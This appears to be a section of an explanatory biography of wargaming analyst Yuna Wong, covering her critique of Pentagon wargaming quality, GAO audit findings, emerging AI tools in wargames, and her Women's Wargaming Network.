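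Wong and her colleagues studied people trying to manage a crisis while machines made some of the decisions, and neither experiment reproduces those conditions. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models show how the models behave but little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so researchers need to study both. A closer test of the 2020 findings would have human players command forces that a real AI system partly controls, and would repeat the game many times.

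Wong's latest known public views on AI are in the 2020 interview. Her biography from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory mentions that she teaches the subject at Georgetown but doesn't include her opinions on it. Her published comments are about military systems and the people who have to manage them. She has no known public position on AI alignment or the risk of human extinction from AI.

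## Her assessment of Pentagon wargaming and the Women's Wargaming Network

In February 2021, nine months after RAND published her case for games, Wong published an article asking whether the Pentagon's own games were working. She wrote it at IDA with Garrett Heath, a retired Army colonel who had led the Joint Staff's Studies, Analysis, and Gaming Division. They began by claiming that much of what the Defense Department calls wargaming isn't wargaming.

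### The 2015 revival

Six years earlier, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work and General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had set out to revive wargaming. Work wrote in a memo that the military's ability to wargame had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. He and Selva pointed to the years between the world wars, when technology changed rapidly and some militaries innovated while others fell behind.

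*Defense Analysis* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the fund that followed, which has received $10 million a year since 2015 to pay for wargames on senior leaders' priorities. Most awards were between $200,000 and $500,000, enough for roughly 20 to 50 games a year, and about half of the funding requests succeeded. The Defense Department also set up a coordinating group and a repository of information about past and planned games.

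Some experienced wargamers met in December 2014 to discuss education and heard that Work would soon take an interest in wargaming. This gave them a few months' warning, but few people were ready to teach. The wargamers spent the next few years organizing conferences to "feed the newbies", the officers whom the Pentagon was suddenly sending to run games. They assumed that interest would eventually die down, but by 2021 it had not.

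### Quality

Wong and Heath wanted the department to check whether its organizations followed practices that wargamers already agreed on, including adjudication and running games in series. A series makes it easier to notice when a result depended on a lucky die roll or one stubborn player. Senior leaders had complained of thin preliminary research, flawed designs and adjudication without a sound basis. Hardly anyone evaluated the scenarios, the adversary players or the plans that went into a game.

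The article lists warning signs an auditor could look for. Games might cluster around a few expected scenarios, or the same plans might recur across games. A service's games might always "validate" its own concept or justify equipment it was already buying. A new ship that does well in ten games out of ten may be a good ship, or the designers may have chosen battles that suit it. Wong suggested a safeguard in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?*, saying that in some wargames "you want them to lose just a little bit" so that the game exposes weaknesses.

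The article's opening charge goes further than the evidence. Wong and Heath gave no count of events without adjudication, and later in the article they treated the share of such events as something the department still had to find out. A GAO audit two years later did not settle the question. It followed a Defense Department guidebook in describing tabletop exercises as a type of structured wargame, so it did not separate out the events that Wong and Heath would have excluded.

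Wong and Heath reported that three-quarters of the repository's users had looked at entries from other organizations. They counted this as significant progress, though many entries lacked basic information about a game's design, scenario and lessons. Heath, while still running the Joint Staff division, had been confident that two of its initiatives would help organizations overcome "traditional information-sharing stovepipes". GAO found that most organizations did not have to upload anything. Several service officials had never heard of the repository, and others thought nobody still maintained it. The three-quarters figure covered only people who used the repository, so it did not measure how many people did not use it.

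GAO also heard complaints of bias. Officials at one command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. Others said that in-house teams may avoid results that embarrass their sponsors. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, blamed such problems partly on a lack of coordination and proposed a single joint center. A center could enforce common standards, but its own biases would then affect far more games.

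### Whether wargames teach anything

Wong and Heath conceded that "little to no empirical research" shows that wargaming, their own profession, promotes learning, creative thinking or problem solving in individuals or organizations. The Defense Department lacked even basic case studies of why some countries learned from their wargames before the Second World War and others did not, although wargamers often cite the Naval War College's games from that period. Military planners, operations research analysts, political scientists and hobbyists dominate the field, but Wong and Heath thought that psychologists and specialists in communication and creativity were better equipped to test whether wargaming has these benefits.

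They also warned of negative learning, in which players pick up false ideas from a game and reason from them afterwards. Suppose a game about defending an island ignores resupply and refills Blue's missile launchers every turn. Blue fires 40 missiles a day and wins within a week, and its players leave convinced that heavy early fire works. The real garrison has 120 missiles, and a new shipment takes 14 days. A commander who repeats the tactic will run out after three days and wait eleven more for the ship, and would have been better prepared without playing the game.

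A researcher could test for both kinds of learning by randomly assigning officers either to play a game or to spend the same hours reading and discussing the same material. Both groups would take a test before, right after and six months later. Some questions would cover points the game represents well, and others points it gets wrong, such as the missile supply.

In 2020, Wong drew on Schelling to argue that games can bring up what nobody had thought of. This is compatible with her doubts in 2021, because the earlier argument is about what games can do and the 2021 article is about how often they do it. If five games in a hundred revealed a danger nobody had thought of and thirty taught their players something false, her argument would hold, but the department might still be worse off for playing them. In the RAND interview, she said only that this is what games "can be good for" and that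 a *good* game leads to new insights. Schelling's point also doesn't establish that players will interpret a surprise correctly, remember it, or persuade their organization to act on it.

GAO largely did not address this question. It limited its audit to analytic games, which people run for research, and excluded those meant mainly to teach. Officials told GAO that a single wargame should not justify a major decision and that it is hard to trace a policy to any one game. That is sensible advice, but it also makes the value of games hard to measure. Becca Wasser, then head of the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, told Gordon, who covered the audit for Air & Space Forces Magazine, that participants in the same game take away different lessons, which adds to the difficulty.

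The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* describes a newer use of wargames. A program announced in 2026 will put officers eligible for promotion to admiral through games to help judge their fitness, supplementing existing criteria such as performance records. How well the games test officers depends on whether those who play well also command well, not on whether playing teaches them anything.

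### Capacity and workforce

Wong and Heath found no obvious shortage of places to hold wargames. The Naval War College ran at least 50 games a year, and the Joint Staff division could run about three dozen events. They expected the new Marine Corps center at Quantico to host more than a dozen games a year. But the Joint Staff's events were tabletop exercises, the format they distrusted elsewhere in the article.

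They were more worried about staffing. Participants at a 2016 meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body, agreed that the existing wargaming community could not meet demand. Two years later, ten organizations answered a query sent to wargaming staff at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as space. Only one of the ten planned to create a permanent wargaming team. The organizations said they were giving the work to people with other jobs and bringing in contractors. Wong and Heath argued that spreading the same money across organizations that don't specialize in wargaming lowers the quality of the work.

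GAO's interviews support them. Eight of the 11 combatant commands said they lacked the resources to meet their wargaming needs. Officials at the Naval War College said they could meet about 40% of the demand for their games. If the college was still running about 50 games a year, it was getting about 125 requests, though some may not have warranted a game. Outside organizations take on part of the excess, but officials complained that these organizations' reports can be slow to arrive and that some lack access to classified information. One FFRDC knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to adjudicate the players' moves.

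People who could fill the gap were hard to find. Defense wargaming had long relied on hobby gamers, who were retiring, and no civilian degree programs existed to train their replacements. The Military Operations Research Society's certificate courses taught only the basics and often had more applicants than places. *Forging Wargamers*, a Marine Corps University book, similarly describes a stagnant labor force and a patchwork system for passing on knowledge.

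GAO found that none of the five services had standard education or qualifications for wargamers, so organizations struggled to identify competent ones. Several had particular trouble finding people who could portray the adversary. This shortage affects what Wong and Heath cared about most, because Blue has no thinking opponent when Red is played badly.

### Progress since the audit

The department accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed three of them, addressed to the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force, after each service set standards for educating or qualifying its wargamers. The Navy now has requirements for game directors, developers and analysts, and in 2026 the Naval War College developed a two-week introductory course.

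Seven of GAO's ten recommendations remain open, including all five that apply to the whole Defense Department. Progress has come where a single service could act alone. The department asked the National Defense University to assess its use of internal and outside wargame providers, and planned to start fixing any problems in 2024. It also paid IDA to study how to share analysis such as wargame results. As of December 2025, it had given GAO no update on either study. None of the recommendations calls for research on whether wargames improve learning.

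Digital methods have advanced since 2021, when Wong and Heath complained that most games still took place on physical tables, although younger recruits had grown up with video games and the Defense Department wanted more digital tools. In September 2026, the U.S. Naval War College (2026) hosted what it calls the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming. In *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, Harper (2026) reported plans for Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary and use a large language model to review their games.

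In the college's Global 21 game, simulation software helped determine which ships each side could find and track, and AI tools searched the game's records for important findings. Compton and colleagues concluded that the AI tools were better at describing the game than at judging what mattered in it, a finding they limit to the tools available on their secure network. Part of the trouble came from the records, in which several adjudicators might describe the same engagement and call the same ship by different names. Compton and colleagues recommend a single identifier for each unit and a time-stamped record linking every decision to the player's reasons and the result. Such records would also supply much of what Wong and Heath found missing from the repository.

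The simulation required more computing power, secure space and specialists who could judge whether its results were believable. Digital games could therefore worsen the staff shortage. Compton and one of his coauthors had already argued in War on the Rocks that more technology does not necessarily make a wargame more rigorous.

### The Women's Wargaming Network

The 2021 article included among its workforce problems a concern that wargaming lacked diversity and so missed other perspectives. Wong was already working on part of this problem through her Women's Wargaming Network, which began at the 2020 Connections conference, an annual meeting of wargamers. The network held its first in-person event at IDA on June 26, 2021, where women from the institute and their guests played board games. By then it had members in Australia, Turkey, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and hoped to become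 a formal nonprofit.

The Women's Wargaming Network aims to help women thrive in professional wargaming through mentoring, contacts and greater visibility. The network also welcomes men and acknowledges that many members would not be wargamers without male colleagues' support, according to its mission statement, reproduced in the Georgetown University Wargaming Society's *The Women's Wargaming Network*.

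Wong told IDA that women too often work as note takers and announcers and "don't receive the core tasks of game design and adjudicators". She added that minority women face even more barriers. Someone who only takes notes gets little practice making decisions and will have less experience to show when the next design job comes up.

In May 2022, Wong discussed these barriers with Margaret McCown, deputy chief of the Joint Staff division that Heath once led. According to a summary of their discussion by CNA (2022), a research organization with its own wargaming team, the problem starts with recruitment. Fewer girls grow up playing strategy board games, and fewer women plan military operations, especially in the combat arms. Senior designers then tend to mentor people who look like them. Even experienced women are more likely to get "political-military" games than operational ones.

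They suggest that a lead designer share the work and develop everyone's skills instead of being the central figure, and that an office do without a rigid division between senior and junior designers. Public commitments such as the Derby House Principles, a statement on diversity and inclusion in wargaming, serve as a warning to opponents of change. The Defense Department could speed up change because it buys so many games and its leaders rotate more quickly than those of outside wargaming organizations. They advise women new to the field to discuss their career goals openly with managers, seek design experience, and find established designers who will champion them to skeptical colleagues.

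The case for the network is about both fairness and the quality of the games. If an organization assigns a qualified woman to take notes because she is a woman, it treats her unfairly even if the game turns out just as well. The evidence that this happens is testimony from Wong and McCown, who know the profession well but offered no figures. Organizations could easily check whether it does by recording who designs, adjudicates and takes notes in each game, and comparing men and women with similar experience.

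According to CNA's summary, Wong and McCown argued that diverse teams make better games because a team without diversity can fall into groupthink when it designs one. Sue Numrich, a colleague at IDA, went further and said that women tend to approach situations differently from men. The groupthink argument is easier to defend because it depends only on differences in experience, which could equally come from adding a psychologist or a logistics officer. Neither argument is backed by a comparison of games by mixed and uniform teams, the same weakness that Wong and Heath found in wargaming as a whole. If diverse teams do make better games, hiring women only to take notes would bring little of the benefit.

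In 2023, GAO listed the network as one of five forums that support the quality of defense wargaming, along with the Joint Staff's coordinating group. The Georgetown society's website still listed it in March 2026. The network's current membership is unknown, and it is unclear whether it ever became a nonprofit or still holds events.
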